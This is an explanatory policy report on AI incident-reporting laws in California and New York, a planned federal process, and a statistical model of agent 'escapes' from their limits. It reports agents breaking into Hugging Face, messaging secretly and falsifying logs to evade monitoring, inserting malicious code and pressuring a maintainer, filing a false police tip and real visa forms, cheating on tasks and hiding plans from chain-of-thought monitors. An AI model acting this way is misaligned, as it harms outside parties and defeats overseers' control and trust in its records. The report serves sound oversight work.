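California has required developers of frontier models to report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. Their deadlines are similar to the EU's, but far fewer events must be reported. Both states also require the largest developers to send regular summaries of catastrophic risks, even if no incident has occurred.

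### California's four critical safety incidents

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
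- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model evading the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

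Developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be a local police force. It is unclear from the act whether developers must also report these incidents to Cal OES. Some of the most urgent incidents could therefore be missing from the state's yearly count, which covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

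### Event reports and hazard summaries

Developers file an incident report under SB 53 only after an incident has occurred. The law also requires a hazard filing from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

| | Incident report | Internal-use summary |
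|---|---|---|
| Who files | Any frontier developer; the public may also file | Large frontier developers |
| When | After a critical safety incident | Usually every three months |
| Prescribed fields | Four | None |
| Likelihood or severity bins | None | None |
| Measure of exposure | None | None |
| Publication | Anonymised totals once a year | None required |

The act requires four fields in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The second field is the most useful for counting incidents, because it should show which of the four definitions applies. The act does not require the model's name and version, the number of people harmed, or the amount of use, but it sets only a minimum, and Cal OES may ask for more. The Cal OES page for its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*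 links to a single portal for both kinds of filing but does not list the questions.

The hazard filing has even less structure. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion create a single severity category with no upper limit, so it covers both a risk to 60 people and a risk to six million. The only test of likelihood is whether the risk is "foreseeable and material". Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes their own risk thresholds, and the act lets them use several tiers, so two companies could place the same hazard in different tiers, much as two military programmes can define "Remote" differently.

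Even the scope of the summary is uncertain. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) points out that the act does not define "internal use". The term could cover employees writing code with an unreleased model, the testing of a model, or both. A company that counts only the first would leave out many situations in which an agent might escape its limits.

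The number of summaries does not measure risk, because five large developers that file every quarter will send 20 a year however safe or dangerous their models are. To compare one quarter with the next, Cal OES would need the same few facts each time, such as the model versions covered, the number of tasks that agents ran internally, and a probability range for each scenario.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a short description of one incident could identify the company, so the published version may contain little more than the number of incidents. The report does not have to cover the internal-use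 summaries, and both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment with the final text on 27 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the amendment brought the act closer to California's law by adopting the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and aligning some key definitions, including much of the wording on catastrophic risk.

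One difference is that in New York, a model's evasion of control counts towards catastrophic risk only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The definition is partly circular, since an assessor must already know what counts as a catastrophic risk to apply it.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
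| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, or another agreed schedule |
| Registration | Not required | Required for large developers by 1 January 2027 |
| Yearly report | Anonymised totals | Public summary of the reports received, with observations on model safety |

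When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a developer has good reason on 1 March to believe that an incident occurred and confirms it on 20 March. New York's deadline is 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would give it until 4 April. The two deadlines would then be a month apart, compared with 12 days if both periods started on the same day.

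New York's registration rule will give the state a list of the large developers that should be filing, which California lacks. If a registered company's quarterly summary is missing, officials can ask why. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, developers must renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the reported facts change materially. The registration portal is already open.

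DIGIT, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, will run the system. DIGIT can make rules, but so far the quarterly deadline comes from guidance, which doesn't prescribe bins or exposure for the summaries. The office will accept reports of suspected incidents from the public. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, DIGIT's yearly report will also recommend changes to the act.

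The current law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that a proposed bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would apply those amounts per day. The bill would also require annual outside audits, quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out, and a senior officer's certification of each filing. These changes would make filings more reliable, but they would not by themselves make more incidents reportable.

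Illinois will start a similar regime at the start of 2027 and add independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. One incident could then lead to reports in three states, but California's four reporting fields don't include an identifier for matching them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and California's threshold

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first prominent test of SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The quoted remark does not specify which condition was missing, but three of the act's four definitions of a reportable incident are fairly easy to rule out from its text.

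| Definition | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Little, since the agents broke into another company's servers | Death or injury |
| Catastrophic risk that materialises | An autonomous cyberattack, and arguably evasion of control | Harm on the scale of 50 people or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | The agents acted outside the test's limits | Death or injury |
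| Deception of the developer | Secret messages and falsified activity logs | Possibly proof of "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The third definition fits the intrusion except for its final words, "causing death or bodily injury". That condition was deliberate. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill lists an amendment narrowing certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

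The second definition is slightly more open to dispute. Cal OES has good grounds for requiring catastrophic-scale harm, because the definition of catastrophic risk depends on the size of the harm. But a lawyer could claim that a catastrophic risk materialises when a model carries out the dangerous conduct, even if the damage is small. An autonomous cyberattack that could have caused $1 billion in damage would then count after causing $1 million.

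The intrusion comes closest to meeting the fourth definition, the only one that requires no harm. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faked logs are a plausible example of deception that subverts a developer's monitoring.

The exception for evaluations probably does not settle whether the law covers this incident. Mission Local summarises the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but the text excludes only those in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, and such a test is not obviously designed to elicit false logs. An evaluation designed to test whether agents would deceive their monitors would clearly fall within the exception.

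The remaining requirement is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act doesn't define a baseline for the increase or how large it must be to count as material. One assessor might say that agents able to hack a company and hide their tracks obviously meet the requirement. Another might say that the agents were trying to get a better score on an exam, and that nothing they did made 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage much more likely. Both positions are defensible, so the official conclusion is reasonable, though another assessor could have reached a different one.

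The timing weakens it somewhat, because Snow spoke on 10 August, before METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August. SB 53 lets developers amend an earlier report, but it has no procedure for reopening a decision that an event was not reportable. New evidence of deception should prompt the developer to apply the fourth definition again, and arguably starts a new 15-day period if the event now meets it.

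New York's law closely follows California's, so it would probably have led to a similar result. Its shorter, 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because the deadline applies only to events that qualify.

SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of a critical safety incident. The Legislature could still amend that definition, and OpenAI itself has called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

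### GovAI's seven recommendations

The think tank GovAI published a policy brief in September 2026 on the gaps that the intrusion exposed in state and EU rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
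4. require more reliable ways to attribute actions to AI agents
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry

The first two would help less in California than they seem to. The agents did enter Hugging Face's servers, so the intrusion was not a near miss for the company. If California extended SB 53 to near misses of its existing categories, an official would have to decide whether the break-in nearly killed someone or nearly caused $1 billion in damage, and might conclude that it did neither. The act already covers incidents from internal use and has a field for them. The main obstacle was the level of harm required, so the list of reportable events would need a new entry, such as a model's unauthorised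 access to an outside system.

The recommendations on investigation, attribution and evidence address a different problem, that of establishing why an agent acted as it did. Cal OES must review each developer report, but it cannot establish this from four fields. In the Hugging Face case, outside investigators had to rely on the access OpenAI granted. They agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, and looked only at activity from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

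Safe harbours matter because incident reports can expose companies to penalties. New York can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework. A candid report might reveal such a failure, so the developer has a reason to write as little as possible or to decide that the event does not need reporting. It is difficult to protect developers for what they report without also excusing the conduct. One option would be to reduce the penalty for a breach that the developer reports promptly and keep the full penalty for one that it hides.

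GovAI also observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. This is good evidence of a gap in public knowledge, but weaker evidence that developers failed to report, because California would keep any reports confidential.

### Reports from beyond frontier developers

Even if all seven recommendations were adopted, they could still apply only to the few companies that train the largest models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for New York, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this scope leaves out much of the danger. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

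One argument against thresholds based on computing power is that they do not measure what an agent can do. A proposed alternative is to classify systems by their autonomy, the setting in which people use them, and the tools they can operate. A modest model with access to a company's payment system may be more dangerous than a frontier model that only answers questions.

They also argue for reports from the whole supply chain. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, usually cannot see what happens on other people's computers. If a business builds an agent on such a model and the agent deletes a customer's files, only the business or the customer can report it. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models. Members of the public can file only if they recognise a critical safety incident.

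Matias and Zhang also raise concerns about the quality of the reports. Reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, can encourage them to mislead testers and investigators, and no reliable method yet prevents this. Incident reports and the analysis that follows them have no common standards. Because the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, Matias and Zhang want strong rules on conflicts of interest and tools that make reports cheaper to file.

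The case for wider sources is persuasive, but the proposed criteria would be harder to apply. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, whereas autonomy and tool access depend on how each customer sets up the product. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. One compromise would be to keep computing power as the test for registration and safety frameworks, but base the duty to report on what the agent did. A business whose agent broke into someone else's system would then have to report it, without needing to know its tier in advance.

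### The case for a high threshold

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow scope of SB 53, telling Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The strongest reason for this scope is the volume of attacks, which would make it impossible to fulfil a duty to report every one that used a frontier model. At the August hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that its systems block almost 31 billion cyber events a day. He also expected it to be very difficult to tell which attacks came from a frontier model.

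A high threshold also leads officials to treat each report as urgent and limits how much sensitive material one state office holds. A detailed account of how an agent defeated a company's controls would be valuable to an attacker. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting actionable information to the right people in time. For example, the company that can repair a newly discovered software flaw may need to know about it before a state official does.

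These are good reasons to keep the triggers for urgent reports narrow, but not to tie almost all of them to death, injury or enormous losses. "Our model entered another organisation's systems without permission" is also a narrow trigger. A developer can usually check its own logs to see whether this happened, and McClellan's problem of attribution is much smaller when the agents are the developer's own.

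The threshold also conflicts with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before policymakers settle on stricter rules. A reporting rule that covers only catastrophes can work well and still produce no evidence for years. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A yearly total of zero reports would not resolve this, since it could mean that no incident occurred, that none qualified, or that a qualifying incident went unreported.

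The internal-use summaries would be a convenient place for a periodic count of incidents below the threshold. Each could include a table of these incidents, grouped by type, and the number of agent tasks run. The Hugging Face intrusion would then appear as one entry for the third quarter of 2026. The state could publish combined figures for all developers if it considered individual figures too sensitive. It would first have to define "internal use" so that every company counted the same tasks.

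### The White House reporting process

The federal government began work on its own reporting process in October 2026. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, told developers to disclose any incident with their models immediately and to repair the damage without delay. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this as the situation in early November.

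Although the process had a designer, it had no set format. The task force did not specify fields, a severity scale or a deadline in hours in its demand. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a company would face for not reporting.

Michael will have to decide which events count. The task force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on AI agents that cross a boundary without being told to, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The Hugging Face intrusion falls under both the task force's interests and the guidance, but the guidance does not cover jailbreaks. If the process puts jailbreaks and unprompted boundary crossings in one category, its total will mix attacks on models with failures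 of models, which need different remedies.

"Immediately" also needs a defined starting point. Hoefer describes a case in which one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The disclosure came perhaps two weeks at most after detection, but more than two months after the event. A form with separate dates for the event, its detection and the report would show whether the delay came from poor monitoring or slow disclosure. California's form has only the date of the incident, though Cal OES can record when the report arrives.

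The federal format could eventually replace the state ones. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards for incident reporting. Developers can then comply by following that document, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. New York has a similar option, but developers who use it must send the state a copy of each report, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If developers in both states switched to a federal process, New York could continue its yearly count, but California's could fall to zero even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

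## Reports on AI agents that exceeded their limits

An AI agent usually goes wrong over many steps, and a form designed for a crash or a faulty scan has no place to record them. Between May and September 2026, developers disclosed a series of events in which agents exceeded the limits their operators had set. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI saw the largest of these events as a sign that people could lose control of such systems. The panel recommended reporting incidents the way aviation and medicine do.

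*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects public reports of 22 incidents since January 2025 in which AI agents exceeded their limits. Bouke examined what each report would need to contain for anyone to calculate a rate from it, and found that none contained enough.

### What each disclosure counts

On 26 August, OpenAI and METR published investigations of the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI agents carried out during a test of their hacking skills. According to these investigations, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 took part in the intrusion. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long tasks and messages between agents. METR found that the agents knew hacking Hugging Face was out of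 scope.

According to Bouke, incident reports of this kind do not give the number of out-of-scope attempts that failed, so a reader cannot tell how many times the agents tried before they got in.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed on 4 August that agents running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had directed hacking activity at real people and organisations during one of its tests. In the worst case, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project.

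AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Because AISI also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, its figures give a rate of 8% of runs, or about 16 actions per 100 runs. The rate applies only to that test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was deliberately running without its cyber safeguards and with internet access. AISI added that a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe incorrectly that its task had no solution.

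Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, collects examples and groups them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting real forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic withholds the organisations' names and gives less detail about each case, both at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It describes the real-world impact as minimal.

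The most widely reported number came from the State Department, which counted 20 visa applications from a test model that submitted the real government form when it should have filled in a practice copy. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a spokesman as saying that the department did not process the applications because all 20 were incomplete. An analyst could record these as 20 submissions, two episodes or one recurring fault.

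| Disclosure | What it counts | What a comparison would also need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR on Hugging Face | Agents and tasks | Out-of-scope attempts, including blocked ones |
| AISI on its cyber test | Actions and runs | Blocked attempts |
| Anthropic in October | Examples in four categories | Names of the organisations and fuller details of each case |

Outsiders' counts of these disclosures vary widely. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company executive counts roughly 30 accounts from four developers between July and October 2026. By his own tally of lab reports and documented instances, the number is most likely over 80. There is no standard unit for counting them.

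### Search effort and delay

The number of disclosed events also depends on how hard a company looks for them, and a developer that never scanned its transcripts would have much less to disclose. In a passage quoted by PJ Media, Anthropic says that its review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests, then added tests in which the model was deliberately given internet access, and later less serious cases. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a scan of about 481 million transcripts identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which models had reached the open internet. Dividing four by 481 million does not give a useful incident rate, because one evaluation can contain many runs and many of the transcripts may come from work in which the model had no way to reach the internet.

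Detection can take months. The table combines dates from Bouke, TechRadar and PJ Media for two events in 2026.

| | OpenAI agent reaches an Australian government portal | Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | 18 July |
| Developer detects it | 11 August (54 days later) | 28 September (72 days later) |
| Developer tells the affected body | 84 days after the event | 7 October (81 days after the event) |
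| Public disclosure | 24 September | 9 October |

In both cases, most of the delay in notification occurred before the developer knew about the event. A shorter legal deadline would have saved the Philadelphia police nine days at most, whereas better monitoring could have saved them more than two months. Bouke notes that most reports of incidents in evaluations omit the detection date.

### A run as a series of attempts

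Bouke models an agent's run as a series of up to K attempts. He uses "hazard" in its statistical sense, meaning the probability that a process ends in a particular way at a given step if it has not already ended. This is unrelated to the OECD's use of the term.

At each attempt, the run can end in one of three ways:

- **Completion**, with probability s: the agent finishes the task within its limits.
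- **Safe stop**, with probability g: the agent declares the task impossible or refers it to a human, and takes no further action.
- **Escape**, with probability e: one of the agent's actions has an effect outside its limits.

Otherwise the run continues. It also continues if the environment blocks an out-of-scope attempt, for example with a firewall. A monitor that can shut down the run adds a fourth ending, with probability d. A run that uses up its budget without reaching any of these endings is unfinished, and Bouke argues that analysts should not count it as a failure.

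The escape hazard is the product of two probabilities:

e = a × b

Here a is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and b is the probability that the environment lets such an attempt take effect. An agent that makes these attempts at 20% of its steps, in an environment that blocks 90% of them, has an escape hazard of 0.02. An agent that makes them at 2% of its steps, in an environment that blocks none, has the same hazard. A count of escapes would be the same in both cases, even though the first calls for better training of the agent and the second for better barriers in the environment.

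Few evaluations measure both how often a model attempts prohibited actions and how often it succeeds. In one by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, or about half of the runs with an attempt. In another that Bouke cites, a model made attempts in 23 of 25 runs (92%) but succeeded in only three, or 13% of the runs with an attempt. Bouke warns against treating the attempt rate as a fixed trait of the agent, since what an agent tries depends on which tools it has and what has already failed.

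### The probability of escape within a budget

If the hazards stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts has a simple formula. Let h be the total hazard of ending, s + g + e + d. For the escape to happen at attempt t, the run must first survive t − 1 attempts, each with probability 1 − h, and then end in escape. The probability is e(1 − h)^(t−1). Adding these terms from t = 1 to t = K gives:

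F = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)^K]

Bouke works through two cases with a budget of ten attempts. In both, completion and escape are the only possible endings, and they are equally likely.

| | Slow run | Fast run |
|---|---|---|
| e and s | 0.01 each | 0.10 each |
| h | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Probability of still running after ten attempts | 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817 | 0.80¹⁰ = 0.107 |
| Probability of escape within ten attempts, F | 0.5 × 0.183 = 0.091 | 0.5 × 0.893 = 0.446 |
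| Probability of escape with no limit on attempts | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Bouke prints 0.092 for the slow run. The unrounded value is 0.0915.)

With unlimited attempts, both agents would escape in half of their runs. Within ten attempts, one is nearly five times as likely to escape as the other, only because its runs end sooner. A published escape rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed.

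The formula also gives a limit on retries. The slow agent's operator could allow up to five attempts and keep the risk of escape at or below 5%. For the fast agent, even a single attempt carries a 10% risk.

Safe stopping matters most when a task is impossible (s = 0). With an escape hazard of 0.02, we can compare an agent that never stops with one that stops safely at 8% of its attempts.

| | Never stops | Stops at 8% of attempts |
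|---|---|---|
| Escape within 10 attempts | 18% | 13% |
| Escape within 100 attempts | 87% | 20% |

Both agents are equally likely to escape on any given attempt, but the one that gives up when it should makes far fewer attempts. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, provides some experimental support for this. When the researchers let GPT-5 flag a task for a human, its rate of cheating on contradictory coding tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Bouke points out that the published figures cannot show whether the model stopped more often or tried to cheat less.

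The chance that at least one agent escapes rises quickly with the number of agents. If ten independent agents each had the slow agent's 9% risk, the combined risk would be about 62%. The Hugging Face agents were not independent, because they exchanged messages. Sharing could raise the risk by spreading methods or lower it by helping agents finish their tasks, and Bouke leaves the effect to be tested by experiments.

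The assumption of constant hazards is the weakest part of the calculation. An agent may behave differently with two attempts left than with fifty, and it may stop or try harder after a blocked attempt. Bouke's more general version lets the hazards change at every attempt, but estimating them takes much more data. Even then, results from one budget may not apply to another.

### The audit of 22 incidents

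Twelve of the 22 incidents happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, three in training and one in deployment. Bouke read 18 of the primary reports in full and relied on secondary sources that quoted the other four.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Could the agent have completed the task within its limits? | No in 6 incidents, unknown in 9 |
| Did the agent stop? | It continued in 13, and 5 reports do not mention stopping |
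| Did several agents take part? | Yes in 7 |
| Was the environment open to the internet? | Yes in 19 |
| Did an out-of-scope effect occur? | Yes in 20 |

The last two rows are easy to overread because public reports would rarely cover an agent that a firewall stopped. Nearly every incident in such a collection will therefore involve an environment that failed to stop the agent. This selection calls for caution about Bouke's conclusion that actual loss of control often reflected persistent agents in permissive environments, and it means that 20 out of 22 is not an estimate of b.

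The safe-stop answers describe both successful and failed attempts to stop. Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. An Anthropic research model ended its attack after realising that the machine it had compromised was unrelated to its task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort, found that the command did not work because of a misconfiguration, and tried to give up seven more times. A form with a single box for whether the agent stopped would record this model the same way as one that never tried.

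Bouke's scheme also cannot represent a stop that follows an escape, because an escape ends the run. Bouke applies this rule to the research model but counts Gemini's behaviour as a safe stop, although the audit records an out-of-scope effect for Gemini.

Coders found some questions hard to answer. A second coder coded the reports without seeing the first answers, and agreement (kappa) was 0.74 on whether several agents took part, 0.62 on safe stopping and 0.33 on whether the task was feasible. The last is about as low as the agreement on severity in the MIT pilot. In most disagreements, one coder gave a definite answer and the other chose "unknown". An answer can also be wrong, as when Bouke codes the task in AISI's report as infeasible, although AISI wrote that the agent was incorrect to believe that no solution existed.

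Dates can be just as ambiguous. Bouke's table dates the Hugging Face incident to May, when OpenAI found an earlier, smaller episode, but the break-in happened in July.

### The ratio of 47

Bouke, citing OpenAI's report, writes that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. The other 7% were among the 700 solved tasks.

If the agents discussed 100 tasks, 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks would be among them, or 47%. So would 7 of the 700 solved tasks, or 1%. The number of discussed tasks cancels out:

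(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore 47 times as likely to appear on the board. This supports OpenAI's view that impossible tasks contributed to the incident, but the ratio measures how often tasks were discussed, not how often they led to break-ins. "Never solved" may also include tasks that are very hard but possible.

Unequal exposure is a bigger problem. An agent moves on once it solves a task, but may keep trying for hours if it can't. If agents made 47 times as many attempts on the unsolved tasks, the rate per attempt would be the same for solved and unsolved tasks. Bouke calls the figure a task-level incidence ratio because OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts.

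A chart in the same report shows that participation in the message board rose with the amount of reasoning the models could do. Bouke estimates from the chart that participation was about zero at the three lowest reasoning settings and about 7% at the highest. More reasoning could make an agent more inclined to break rules, or just give it more time to do so.

### The audit of 102 evaluations

Evaluations should be a better source of rates than incident reports, because researchers control the conditions and can record every attempt. Bouke audited 102 of them from the same period:

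- 87 recorded an out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's rules.
- 26 treated a safe stop as an outcome in its own right, and 20 of these also recorded escapes or violations that way.
- 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, 12 of them only partly.
- 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing.
- 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget.

The evaluations used 17 units for an attempt, including tool calls, turns, whole runs and minutes. Readers cannot compare a hazard of 0.01 per tool call with one of 0.01 per minute unless they know how many calls the agent makes in a minute. Step-by-step records were released for only 26 evaluations, and only in part for six of those. None of the 26 met all the conditions for estimating the full model.

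Some of the counts are uncertain. If an evaluation did not mention whether it separated exhaustion from failure, the audit recorded a "no". When an adjudicator reviewed 550 answers in 50 evaluations, the final answer matched both earlier codings in only 42% of cases. Bouke tested the effect of this uncertainty by resolving every doubtful answer in one direction and then the other. Either way, fewer than half of the evaluations treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, so the main finding held.

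The audit, however, is a preprint by one author, who chose the questions to suit their own model. A collection of 22 incidents is too small for most statistics, and it covers only events that someone noticed and chose to disclose, so developers that publish nothing contribute no incidents.

### The proposed minimum record

Bouke proposes a record with one row for every attempt. Its main fields are:

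| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | The run, test scenario, model, agent and any group of linked runs |
| Feasibility | Whether the agent could complete the task within its limits |
| Budget | The number of attempts allowed, and whether the agent knew it |
| Attempt number | Position in the run, in a stated unit |
| Event | Completion, safe stop, escape, blocked attempt, shutdown by a monitor, or ordinary continuation |
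| Effect | Whether an out-of-scope attempt took effect |
| Stop attempted | Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the system let it |
| Monitor | None, watching only, or able to end the run |
| After an escape | Any detection, recovery or stop that followed |
| Source | The location of the raw log |

These rows make the calculation simple. If a log of 1,000 attempts contained 50 that went out of scope, and five of those took effect, a would be 0.05, b would be 0.1 and e would be 0.005. Incident reports would cover at most the five that took effect.

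For incident reports, Bouke asks for much less: whether the task was feasible, whether the agent could stop and did, how the environment let the effect happen, how many agents took part and through what channel, and the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. The audit's entry for a production database deletion in July 2025, which matches the Replit case, shows the benefit by marking the agent's route as prohibited. None of the three international templates had a specific field for that fact.

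The short list omits the number of attempts, which is a serious gap because even a thousand complete incident reports would not yield a rate. Adding the number of attempts made in the run and the number the environment blocked would help considerably.

### Logs that explain causes

A coded row shows that an agent went out of scope on its 14th attempt, but not why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell and colleagues, is more useful for explaining the cause. It describes incidents as the result of a chain of causes, which fall into three types. System factors are choices made in developing the agent, such as its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

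The case of the State Department forms fits this framework well. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that either the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. A missing practice form is a contextual factor. Accidentally closing the form and treating the real one as a substitute are errors by the agent. Training that rewarded finishing the task regardless of the consequences would be a system factor, but nobody could establish that from the submitted forms.

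To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about its tools. Activity logs can include the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. They cite a case in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed that it planned to skip the tests of its code. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for such reasoning can teach it to hide the plan, so investigators can't rule out misbehaviour just because the chain of thought shows no sign of it.

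A second record can help reveal false or missing information in the first. The agents in the Hugging Face case falsified some of their activity logs. Bouke notes that if agents hide their attempts from a monitor, the estimates of a and e will be too low. The executive writing in TechRadar recommends relying on logs made by the system that the agent acts on, since the agent doesn't write them. In Philadelphia, for example, the police website flagged the false tip as spam more than two months before Anthropic found the submission.

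Someone also has to collect logs and review them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone collected network logs during the company's cybersecurity tests and who was responsible for reviewing them. The office noted that Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed the question.

Even people working from the same logs may emphasise different causes. According to TechRadar, Anthropic mainly attributed its incidents to failures in the test setup and operations. But its September assessment also found two recurring problems in Claude's behaviour. Anthropic calls them biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Both accounts can be true, but a form that allows only one cause would leave one of them out.

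### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write "AI". The Trump administration has adopted the term, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

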